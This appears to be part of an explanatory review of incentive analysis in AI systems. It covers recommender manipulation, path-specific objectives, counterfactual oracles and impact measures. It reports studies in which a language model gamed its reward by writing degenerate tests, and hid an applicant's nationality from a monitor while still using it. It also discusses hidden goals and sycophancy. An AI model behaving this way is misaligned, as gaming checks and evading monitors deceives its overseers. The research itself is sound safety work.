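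*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid towards a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

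This result doesn't show whether reaching the key was one of the model's goals or the key merely distracted it. Either way, the objective gave it no reason to go to the key. Arghal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. That is progress towards identifying the model's beliefs, but it doesn't establish the model's goals. A grid that the model can see in full is also much simpler than a conversation with a person.

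Behavioural evidence also has limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well anyone could predict an agent's behaviour in new settings from its past behaviour, assuming the agent acts on an internal model of the world. Arghal and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a system with the wrong goals might behave well because doing so is useful to it. So if a company says its tests found no sign of a hidden goal, it is worth asking how much the test settings differed from those in which people will use the tool.

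### The model or the company that selects it

Even if we knew exactly what a model was pursuing, we might apply the incentive test to the wrong agent. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reward. The training process is an agent, but the policy generally isn't one once training ends and it is frozen.

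A company can therefore say, correctly, that its frozen model will not adapt to get better at changing people's minds. But if the company replaces the model every month, its choice of replacements can still favour models that change people's minds. Suppose it trains ten news summarisers purely for accuracy and keeps whichever one brings in the most subscriptions. In a diagram of any one summariser, the objective is accuracy, and there may be no path to it through readers' opinions. If the diagram treats the company as the agent, the decision is which summariser to release, and there may well be a path from that decision through readers' opinions to subscriptions. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that this kind of selection can bring out an incentive that each model's own training leaves hidden.

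Leaving the company's choice out of the diagram can cause an error that is easy to miss. Kenton and colleagues show that if a modeller omits a decision, their procedure instead labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. The summaries would then appear to be the decision. A modeller can check for this by asking whether the company would have released a different model if readers' opinions had responded differently to the summaries. If so, the company's choice belongs in the diagram.

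Other people can also create incentives that a single-agent diagram misses. Carey notes that if someone observes a system's policy and responds strategically, the policy can have an influence along routes that aren't in the graph. For example, a recommender chooses among posts that already exist, so the diagram has no arrow from its choice to the supply of posts. But writers who notice that it favours outrage will write more of it. The test would find no control incentive on what the writers produce, even though the policy affects it and the recommender gets more clicks as a result.

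## Removing the incentive, and what the experiments found

If a recommender's diagram has a path from its posts through users' opinions to clicks, its designers could try to penalise it for pushing opinions the wrong way, but they would have to decide which way is wrong. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives several reasons why this may not work. There may be no ethical ranking of political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The law may forbid a trading system from steering an asset's price at all, even towards a sensible value. And if the system can influence the mechanism that computes its reward, a penalty for tampering may do nothing, because the system could switch the penalty off by tampering.

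The paper instead proposes that designers score each output as if the delicate variable had followed its natural course, meaning the course it would have taken under some default output. This is a *path-specific objective*, because it ignores any benefit that passes through the delicate variable and counts benefits that arrive by other paths.

In the notation of the three-arrow diagram, ordinary training scores a choice of posts d by the expected clicks

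$$E[f_U(d, W_d, \varepsilon_U)],$$

where $W_d$ stands for the user's opinions after she has seen d. A path-specific objective picks a default output $\bar d$ and scores d by

$$E[f_U(d, W_{\bar d}, \varepsilon_U)].$$

Only the subscript on W has changed. This is the same kind of nested counterfactual as in the test for a control incentive, but here the designers train the system on it. (The formal definition also subtracts the score of the default output, which is the same for every d and so doesn't affect which one is best.)

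In the example of cat and panda posts, a path-specific objective reverses the recommender's choice. With five cat posts as the default, five panda posts get 2.0 expected clicks in reality but score only 0.66, because the score uses the opinion of pandas that the user would have had after the cat posts. Five cat posts still score 0.97, so the recommender shows cats. If the user instead fell in love with pandas because a cub was born at the local zoo, she would have loved them even after five cat posts, so the panda posts would score the full 5.0 and the recommender would show them. The recommender therefore gains nothing by changing her tastes, though it still responds when they change for other reasons.

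The incentive disappears because $W_{\bar d}$ is the same whichever posts the system chooses. When the score is calculated, no path leads from the posts to her opinions, so by the arrow criterion there is no control incentive. When the system makes many decisions, the designers also have to cut the indirect routes to the delicate variable, such as posts that change how much she uses the app, which then changes her opinions. And they have to assume some policy for the later decisions when they score the current one.

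The posts can still change her opinions in the world as a side effect.

### Estimating the natural course

Nobody can look up what a user's opinions would have been, so the designers need an estimate. The paper suggests three ways to get one:

- Choose a default policy that the designers trust, and simulate how her opinions would develop under it. The paper considers this the most principled option, but it takes a good simulation of the user.
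- Write a rule for how opinions tend to change by themselves, and apply it to her current ones.
- Freeze her opinions as they are now, or as they were at the start. This is reasonable if they would change little over the period.

The three can give different results. A simulation that includes the news about the panda cub would predict that the user comes to love pandas, but an estimate frozen the week before would not, so a site using that estimate would keep showing cats to someone who wanted pandas.

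Whichever method the designers choose, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the output they are scoring. Otherwise, the system again has an incentive to influence her opinions. If they meet that condition, even a bad estimate removes the incentive, but the recommendations get worse because they are based on a wrong estimate of what she wants.

The score is hard to estimate well because it depends on the clicks of someone who saw one set of posts but holds the opinions of someone who saw another, a combination that can't occur. This problem can be avoided for a single decision. Suppose that calm headlines leave 20% of readers fearful and alarming ones leave 70% fearful. Fearful readers click on an alarming headline 80% of the time and other readers 40% of the time. Everyone clicks on calm headlines half the time.

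- Ordinary score of an alarming headline: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68
- Path-specific score, with calm headlines as the default: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48

The calm headline scores 0.50 under both objectives, so ordinary training favours the alarming headline and the path-specific objective favours the calm one. The designers could measure all these numbers by showing headlines to random groups and recording their fear and clicks. The calculation is valid if nothing missing from the diagram, such as a reader's bad day, affects both fear and clicks.

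This generally stops working when there are several decisions. Suppose the first post affects how long the user stays in the app, and that time affects both her later opinions and, separately, her later clicks. Calculating the path-specific score requires the actual time on the route to clicks and the default time on the route to opinions. If the actual time is two hours and the default is ten minutes, no experiment can produce a user who spent both amounts of time in the app on the same evening. The paper uses a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to conclude that experiments alone can't identify these scores beyond a single time step.

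Carey reports that Carroll and co-authors found a way in 2022, under a set of natural assumptions, to infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in her behaviour, and from those opinions the clicks she would have given. In a simulation, the designers can compute the score directly because they wrote the rules for how the simulated users change. Both tests of path-specific objectives in the 2022 paper were run in simulations.

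### Frozen preferences and unread answers

Several earlier designs turn out to be path-specific objectives under other names. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones, which freezes the delicate variable. Changing the real user then gives the system no reward, as long as the model that predicts her clicks learned only her original preferences. Carey describes a variant in which the reward is the clicks she would give if she had seen only *inert* posts, which don't change her preferences. The recommender still has a control incentive on these hypothetical clicks, so it has a reason to find posts she likes.

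The counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads, follows the same principle, with an unread answer as the default. This also avoids much of the difficulty of estimating the natural course, because the designers occasionally leave an answer unread and observe what happens.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, write the reward as

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o),$$

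where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the best answer under it is the expected value of F. One example is $-(F - o)^2$, the squared error with a minus sign. Since the oracle scores only when its answer is hidden, its best answer is $E[F \mid E]$, the value to expect if nobody reads it. The draw would hide the answer only rarely, so people could use the system most of the time.

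They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, it was partly self-fulfilling, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 by itself, the network learned to forecast 6. That was right when nobody saw the forecast, but when it was public, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

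An oracle trained on its public forecasts could score better by forecasting 10.5, because the company would then earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 and the forecast would be perfect. In this example, the system with the incentive would move the profit from 6 to 10.5, and the system without it would move the profit from 6 to 7.8. The increase of 1.8 that remains without the incentive is a side effect of publishing an honest answer. Removing the incentive also makes the public forecast wrong.

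*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the answers will prevent what they predict, which would make the forecast wrong. It also proposes a variant in which the erasure happens only in the world model the system plans with, so no real answer has to be hidden. This is more convenient, but the system then relies on its model, not on real cases, to learn what happens when an answer goes unread. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the approach can also work without a reward function, for a system that only predicts how a sequence continues.

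The question must still be one that an automatic system can check when the answer is hidden. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment in those cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the question to a second oracle after the first one's answer has been hidden. The first oracle might anticipate this, and its best answer would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Two banks that ran separate oracles, each with its own random draw, could have the same problem without knowing it.

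### Barging

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* uses a small task to show how a path-specific objective affects behaviour. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river and then take the short path. The person's position is the delicate variable.

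An ordinary agent barges and earns 10. If the designers knew to set a penalty of 11 for barging, it would earn −1 instead, and that would solve the problem. But the task represents cases where nobody can write the penalty.

Under the path-specific objective, the score is computed as if the person always stayed on the short path. That path therefore earns nothing, so barging doesn't help, and the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. The ordinary agent gets 10, but the reward didn't capture everything the designers wanted.

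The researchers then made the agent clumsy, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step. Sometimes it accidentally barged the person into the river and then took the short path, since that was now the best route. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for accidental barging, close to the reward of 1 for an agent that never acted at random.

The paper argues that this flexibility is often what we want, and for a cleared path it seems harmless. It is more worrying in a recommender. Suppose a news app accidentally makes a user anxious, and anxious people click on more crime stories. If the designers regularly update the frozen copy of her state, the copy will come to reflect her anxiety, and the app will show her crime stories. It had no incentive to make her anxious, but it can still get more clicks because she is.

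The task also leaves out side effects of the behaviour the designers approve of. If the long path were so narrow that anyone who took it knocked a second person into the water, the agent would still take it and earn its reward of 1.

### How selection among models brings out an incentive

Designers often try a simpler way of dealing with bad incentives, which is to train a system to be *myopic*, so that it optimises only the immediate result of each output. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how well this works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it will later receive. For instance, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

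They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *hidden* if the learner acts as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and training. Myopic training hides the incentive to change users without removing it. More predictable users would still improve performance, but only later than the training takes into account.

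One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Its reward is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and one point less in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should defect every time. Defecting is the desired behaviour in this test because cooperating means giving up reward now to change the agent's own future circumstances.

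Ordinary myopic learners did defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common technique that trains many learners side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated. The reward was unchanged and each learner was still myopic, but learners that happened to cooperate did better over an interval, so the selection step copied them.

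A second test gave the same result for pure prediction. The learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners without the selection step stayed near zero, while those with it often drifted above 0.5, which worsened their current score but improved later ones.

Looking further ahead is only part of the explanation, because the selection step brought out cooperation even when it came after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responded to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it probably starts from a better position and looks like a better agent. To check this, they ran myopic Q-learning without any selection among learners. Given a particular starting state and one artificial memory, the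 learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without these, it always learned to defect. So the correlation can produce cooperation without selection, though in this test it did so only with that setup.

Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its circumstances, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours that behaviour. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without selection, and it stopped the Q-learners from settling on cooperation. With only ten learners and selection after every round, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

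Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user type an article increased that type's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but the users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience.

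The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, the ones with population-based training caused less change than the others. Krueger and colleagues take this to suggest that only fairly strong learners could detect the incentive. If that holds more widely, a company that finds no sign of steering in a weak version of a system has learned little about the strong version.

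Context swapping didn't help in this simulation. The copies of the environment started with the same users but diverged as different recommenders influenced them, so a learner moved to a new copy faced users with different habits. The method assumes that the copies stay interchangeable, which is unlikely for real communities of readers.

### The recommender experiment of 2022

Two years later, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* reused the simulator with 10 user types, 10 article types, 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds per run. The paper treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. The researchers changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy, so that it assumed interests had followed their natural course, and left each recommender's own learning unchanged. They tried all three estimates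 of that course: interests frozen at the start, a simulation under a policy that recommends at random, and a rule that slightly strengthens each user type's preference for its favourite topic at every step.

In this simulator, all three slowed the drift in interests compared with ordinary selection, and the simulated policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed about as much as before, and the extra computation added less than 15% to the training time.

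But the drift did not stop. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, because it repeatedly showed people their favourite topics. This drift was a side effect of recommending accurately, and a path-specific objective doesn't prevent it. The objective would make the system safe only if users' interests were stable, and in the researchers' simulator they weren't.

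Context swapping reduced the drift in users' interests at first, because changing environments at every step slowed the recommenders' learning. Later, the variety made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift. Someone who had stopped the experiment early would have concluded that the method protected users. The paper also points out that each learner eventually returned to environments it had visited before, so context swapping weakened the incentive without removing it.

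These results come from a toy setup. The recommender was a neural network with a single layer of 100 units, and the simulated users had no friends or other sources of news and could not get bored. The experiments show that a system can lose its incentive to influence users and still change them. But the researchers wrote the rule that determined the size of the remaining change, so that size is not evidence of how much real users would drift.

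### Tests on language models

More recent work has applied the idea of removing an incentive from training to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high reward in a way that its designers wouldn't want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, with an early action setting up a later reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system optimises only the reward for its current step, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing how things turn out.

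A path-specific objective excludes benefits that pass through one chosen variable, while MONA excludes all benefits that arrive through later steps. Farquhar and colleagues use the same causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, but a MONA agent has one only on the current step and its rewards.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic check rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if every test of a prime-number checker uses a prime, the program can pass by always answering yes. The model's measured reward went up, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured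 reward was lower and the code was much better. Both results come from ten runs.

In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application and then decided on it, while a monitor looked for mentions of the applicant's nationality. The model learned to hide the nationality in the rewritten text and use it in the decision under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

This is better evidence than the simulated recommender that changing the training objective can change what a fairly capable model does. But the tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed them to produce the hack. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the hacking can come back if the overseer's approval depends on how things turned out. That fits with what Krueger and colleagues found about selection, and hacking could also return if a company chose among MONA-trained models by their results with users.

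MONA also offers little protection against a single reply that changes someone's mind. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't fix sycophancy, where a model tells people what they already believe, because the model is rewarded for flattery in the same step. A MONA agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its action will be. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend training today's systems with it, because it may reduce performance and they consider the present risks limited.

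Assistants may well face this kind of single-step incentive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations that can weaken people's reliance on their own judgement, such as when a user asks the assistant to settle a question about her values and it simply does. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations and built a set of 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies. They then looked at which replies a *preference model* favoured. A preference model predicts which answers people will like, and developers use its scores as a reward when they train assistants. The model sometimes favoured the disempowering reply when a better one was available, though less strongly than raw user feedback would suggest.

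The study didn't test a path-specific objective. To build one for this case, designers would score each reply by the rating the user would have given it if she held the views a neutral answer would have left her with. They would have to estimate those views, and in a long conversation they would face the same problem as with time spent in the app, because each reply affects both what she thinks and what she asks next. *Who's in Charge?* suggests instead that developers make people's empowerment part of the training signal. Developers would then have to specify what a good outcome looks like, which path-specific objectives were meant to make unnecessary. That may be feasible here, because a developer can reward an assistant for leaving a decision to the user without ranking the decisions she might make.

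## Testing whether a system can affect a variable

Scoring the recommender as if the user's opinion of pandas never changed did protect her opinion, but only because she clicked on cat posts more often (50% of the time) than on her first panda post (40%). Suppose that panda posts are a little more appealing, and she clicks on her first one 55% of the time. The designers score the posts in the same way as before:

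- Five cat posts: 0.97 clicks, as before
- Five panda posts: 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.17 + 0.09 + 0.05, or about 1.16 clicks

Any mixture of cats and pandas scores in between, so the recommender shows five panda posts. It has no control incentive on her opinion, because her opinion no longer affects the score. But she still clicks on the first panda post 55% of the time, and becomes fond of pandas whenever she does. A recommender that maximised real clicks would also show her five panda posts, for an expected 2.75 clicks, so it would change her opinion just as often.

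The result depends on how often an indifferent user clicks on her first panda post. If she clicks 49% of the time, removing her opinion from the score means no user's opinion changes. If she clicks 51% of the time, the panda posts get only 0.04 more clicks than the cat posts, but 51% of users become fond of pandas. The diagram has the same arrows in both cases, so to tell them apart, designers need a test that detects changes to her opinion whether or not the recommender benefits from them.

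### The impact incentive

Unlike the control incentive of Everitt and colleagues, the *impact incentive* that Carey defines includes side effects. To decide whether a system has one on a variable W, we first have to choose a baseline policy π′, a distance δ between two values of W, and a threshold c greater than zero. The system has an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$E[\delta(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon), W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon))] > c.$$

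In the new panda example, let the baseline be five cat posts, which never make anyone fond of pandas. Let δ be 1 if a user ends up with a different opinion under the two policies and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy is to show five panda posts, which changes the opinion of 55% of users, so the average distance is 0.55. The recommender therefore has an impact incentive on users' opinions for any threshold below 0.55. In the original example, the cat posts are optimal under the same scoring, so the distance is 0 and there is no impact incentive.

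A system has an impact incentive on W if it can't do as well as possible on its objective without changing W. The word "incentive" is a little misleading, since the system may gain nothing from the change itself.

Carey restricts W to variables that the decision can't influence, but his theorem implies that such variables never have an impact incentive. The theorem and his examples need W to be downstream of the decision, so the restriction is presumably a slip. He also requires the expected distance to exceed c "for some assignment" of the circumstances ε. This could mean that the system changes the average user by more than c, or that it changes at least one user by more than c. These are very different standards when a harm falls on a few people. If a chatbot makes one user in ten thousand delusional and doesn't affect the others, its average effect on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.0001, which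 is below almost any threshold someone would choose.

A system can also have a large effect without an impact incentive, because the definition covers only effects that every optimal policy has. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender does equally well whether it shows its user addictive videos or the genre she likes. It has no impact incentive on her cravings, compared with showing her nothing, because one of its optimal policies creates no cravings.

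### Which effects the arrows can rule out

Carey proves that a diagram with a single decision admits an impact incentive on W if and only if both W and the objective U are downstream of the decision D. Together with the path test for control incentives, this gives three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

- The system can have an effect on W only if a directed path leads from D to W.
- It can have an impact incentive on W only if one directed path leads from D to W and another, or the same one, leads from D to U.
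- It can have a control incentive on W only if a single directed path leads from D through W to U.

An impact incentive requires both W and U to be downstream of D. If no path leads from D to W, then W is the same under every policy, and the distance is always 0. If no path leads from D to U, the system's output can't change its score, so every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which doesn't move W. For the other direction, Carey again constructs a system in which the other variables copy D, so the optimal policy moves W from 0 to 1 compared with a baseline that always chooses 0.

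Like the test for control incentives, this test can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists. It is also weaker in one respect, because a diagram passes if *some* baseline and *some* distance would give an impact incentive, and that baseline may not interest anyone.

A decision often affects both W and U without its effect on U passing through W. Suppose a delivery firm's route planner minimises driving time. Vans can take a main road in 30 minutes or a residential street in 25, so the planner sends sixty vans a night down the residential street. The residents' sleep doesn't affect driving time, so the planner has no control incentive on it. But every optimal policy wakes the residents up, so the planner has an impact incentive on their sleep compared with using the main road. A path-specific objective would change nothing here, because there is no benefit through the residents'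 sleep to remove.

Only the absence of any path from D to W guarantees that the system will have no effect on W. This guarantee also holds for real systems, because the argument for it doesn't assume that the system is optimal. A weather forecast can't change tomorrow's rain, but it can change how many people go to the beach and how much ice cream they buy there. Once people read a system's output, most of what they then believe or do is downstream of it, so this condition rarely rules out an effect on the variables that users worry about.

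### Predictors that learn only from old records

Incentives are least worrying when a system's output can't affect its objective. Many ordinary predictors are like this. Suppose a school buys a program that predicts which pupils will drop out. The developer trained it on the records of pupils who had left by 2020 and scored it on other records from the same years. Teachers now use its forecasts to decide which pupils get extra tutoring.

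The diagram has a path from today's forecast, through tutoring, to whether a pupil graduates, but none from today's forecast to the program's score, because the developer finished scoring before the school saw any forecasts. The score would be the same whether the program forecast honestly today, flagged everyone, or flagged no one. The program therefore has no control incentive or impact incentive on graduation, whatever the baseline or threshold.

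The effect on graduation can still be large. Suppose 100 pupils are at serious risk, and 40% of them would graduate without tutoring and 70% with it. Without the program, teachers would spot and tutor half of them, and 55 would graduate. If the program flags all 100 and teachers tutor them, 70 graduate, 15 more than without the program. But suppose the program relies on absence records and now flags none of these pupils because the school has changed how it records absences. If teachers trust the program and tutor other pupils instead, only 40 graduate, 15 fewer than without it. A program that flags all of these pupils and one that flags none could have had the same score on the old records.

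The program can't produce just any forecast, because it applies the rule it learned from the old records to today's pupils. This makes its effect more predictable. If the rule underestimates the risk for quiet pupils, they will miss out on tutoring in every school that uses the program. But the program still gains nothing from these pupils dropping out, and its effect on them depends on what teachers do with the forecasts.

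The fact that a predictor learned only from a fixed set of data is a good reason to think it has no incentive to change the world, but almost no evidence of how much it will change it. The argument about incentives also depends on two facts that a reviewer can check. The first is whether people were already acting on an earlier predictor when they made the records. If they were, the records contain that predictor's influence, and the new one may learn to reproduce it. The second is whether the developer adds new records later. If the developer of a program that predicts graduation retrains it every summer on that year's pupils and keeps the version that predicted them best, its forecasts can affect its score by changing who graduates. For example, if teachers give up on pupils the program flags as unlikely to graduate, the harm this does to the pupils makes the program more accurate.

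### Choosing the baseline

Because the diagram can't give the size of an effect, someone has to measure it against a baseline. In the new panda example, 55% of users become fond of pandas. The share who would have become fond of them anyway depends on the baseline:

- Five cat posts: 0%, so the effect is 55 percentage points.
- Five posts, each a cat or a panda with equal probability: about 37%, so the effect is about 18 points.
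- Last year's recommender, which already showed only pandas: 55%, so there is no effect.

(For the random mixture, each post has a 27.5% chance of converting a user who is still reading and still indifferent, and a 25% chance of keeping her there unconverted. Over five posts the chances of conversion add up to 37%.)

Which of these baselines is correct depends on the decision being made. A site choosing between two recommenders should compare them with each other, but a parent deciding whether a child should use the site at all needs a comparison with what the child would do otherwise, such as reading a book or using a different site. The comparison with last year's recommender deserves the most suspicion. If each version differs only slightly from the last, a company could truthfully report a tiny effect every year while users drift far from where they would have been without the site.

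### Choosing the distance

Carey's definition compares the same user under two policies, which no experiment can do. He points out that an experiment can instead compare the distribution of W (how common each value is) under each policy.

He suggests the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

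It is 0 when the distributions are the same. If P is the recommender's distribution of opinions and Q is that of the random mixture, the two possible opinions give

$$0.55 \ln \frac{0.55}{0.37} + 0.45 \ln \frac{0.45}{0.63} \approx 0.07.$$

With the cat posts as the baseline, Q gives fondness for pandas a probability of 0, so the divergence is infinite. It would be infinite even if the recommender changed only one user in a million. The divergence is therefore a poor measure when the system can produce outcomes that never happen under the baseline. The difference in the share of users who become fond of pandas is then simpler to report.

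Comparing distributions also misses changes that cancel out. Suppose 100 people use a political chatbot, and half of them support a new tax. The chatbot persuades 20 supporters to oppose the tax and 20 opponents to support it. Half still support the tax, so the distributions are identical, but 40% have changed their minds.

In the panda example, 55% of users become fond of pandas under the recommender and 37% under the random mixture. The choice between the two policies might change the opinions of as few as 18% of users or as many as 92%. It is 18% if everyone who would become fond of pandas under the mixture also would under the recommender, and 92% if no one would become fond of them under both. Asking users for their opinions beforehand and comparing those who started out alike can narrow the range.

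An average shows even less of a system's effect than a distribution does. If a news feed moves half of its readers from the middle of a five-point political scale to one end and the other half to the opposite end, the average stays in the middle. Someone worried about polarisation should therefore look at the whole distribution.

The choice of distance also determines how we weigh a small change to many people against a large change to a few. Moving 100 readers by one point on that scale and moving 25 of them by four points both give an average distance of 1 point per reader. If δ is the square of the distance, the averages are 1 and 4. A reviewer concerned mainly about extremism might prefer the squared distance, and one concerned about a close election might prefer the unsquared distance.

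An experiment also needs a comparison group that the system doesn't influence. If users in the two groups talk to each other, some of the recommender's effect spreads to the comparison group, and the measured effect may be too small. Some variables have no comparison group. A forecast that a company will go bankrupt may affect its share price, but there is no share price unaffected by the forecast to compare it with.

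### Carroll and colleagues' wider use of "incentive"

Some researchers count side effects as something that a system has an incentive to cause. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that serve people whose preferences change over time, partly because of the system. They write $\theta_t$ for everything about a person's state of mind at step t that affects how she rates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their baseline is an *inaction policy*, $\pi_{noop}$, which does nothing at every step. An objective creates "incentives for reward influence" if, for every optimal policy π\*,

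$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop}),$$

where $\xi^\theta$ is the whole sequence of her states of mind.

This is similar to Carey's impact incentive, but the baseline is always inaction and there is no threshold, so any difference counts. It compares distributions rather than individuals, and covers her states of mind over the whole period. Carroll and colleagues note that their definition is broader than the earlier ones based on causal influence diagrams.

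Carroll and colleagues want a broader definition because a system can influence people badly even if its score ignores the change in their preferences. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it. Suppose the designers score the assistant by Derek's original preferences, hoping to remove any reason for it to change them. The best policy is then to get him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, even though he is miserable. The change in his preferences doesn't raise the assistant's score, so it is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues accept that this scoring removes "direct" incentives to influence his preferences, but the assistant still influences them.

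A path-specific objective doesn't solve this either, because Derek would still have wanted to be a poet if the assistant had done nothing.

In another example, Bob can be either an ordinary person who never wants to see conspiracy theories or a conspiracy theorist who always does. If the designers score the system by Bob's initial preferences and he starts as an ordinary person, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest by chance, it draws him back in against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Without the system, he would have become an ordinary person.

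Their example of clickbait shows that giving a system a control incentive can sometimes reduce the harm it does. Suppose a clickbait headline gets 3 clicks from a user today and an honest one gets 2, but after clickbait she trusts the site less and clicks only once a day. If the system counts only today's clicks, it chooses clickbait. It has no control incentive on her trust, because the loss of trust comes too late to affect its score. Now suppose it counts clicks over five days. Clickbait today leads to 7 clicks, and an honest headline today can lead to at least 10, so the system chooses the honest headline. It now has a control incentive on her trust, and it acts to preserve that trust. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

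Longer horizons are not safer in general. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible states of mind, the system can move her permanently from one to the other, and the system's reward is the rating she gives at the time. They prove that if changing her leads to a higher average rating in the long run than any policy that leaves her as she is, then every optimal policy will change her when the horizon is long enough.

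They also use the broader definition to compare eight possible objectives for AI systems, including ones similar to those behind current recommenders and chatbots. All eight have flaws. Some lead to undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that in many of the examples the only optimal policy is to do nothing. For instance, one objective lets the system maximise a person's ratings only if her preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. This prevents the system from influencing her preferences, but in most of the examples it leaves the system with nothing useful to do. The researchers chose the ratings in these toy examples, so the results show that an objective can go wrong, but not how often it would.

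Which usage is more helpful depends on the decision. A designer who wants to fix a system needs to know whether it has a control incentive. If a recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because his later ratings will be higher, the designer can remove that incentive by scoring the recommender on his original preferences. That wouldn't help Derek, because his original preferences are what make the assistant go wrong. Someone deciding whether people should use the system needs to know how it will affect them when it performs well, and the broader definition comes closer to answering that.

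But the broader definition doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Under it, a good maths tutor has an incentive to influence its pupils' beliefs, even though the pupils want that influence. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that influence may be the main benefit of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. In a safety report, "incentive to influence users" could therefore mean that the system benefits from the influence, or only that the influence comes with good performance, so readers should check which is meant.

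The program that predicts which pupils will drop out has no incentive to influence anyone under either usage, even Carroll and colleagues' definition. It is scored on old records, so its forecasts about today's pupils don't change its score. To find out whether it nevertheless helps or harms pupils, the school could first introduce it in some randomly chosen classes and compare their graduation rates with those of the other classes.

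## When side effects favour the same outcome as manipulation

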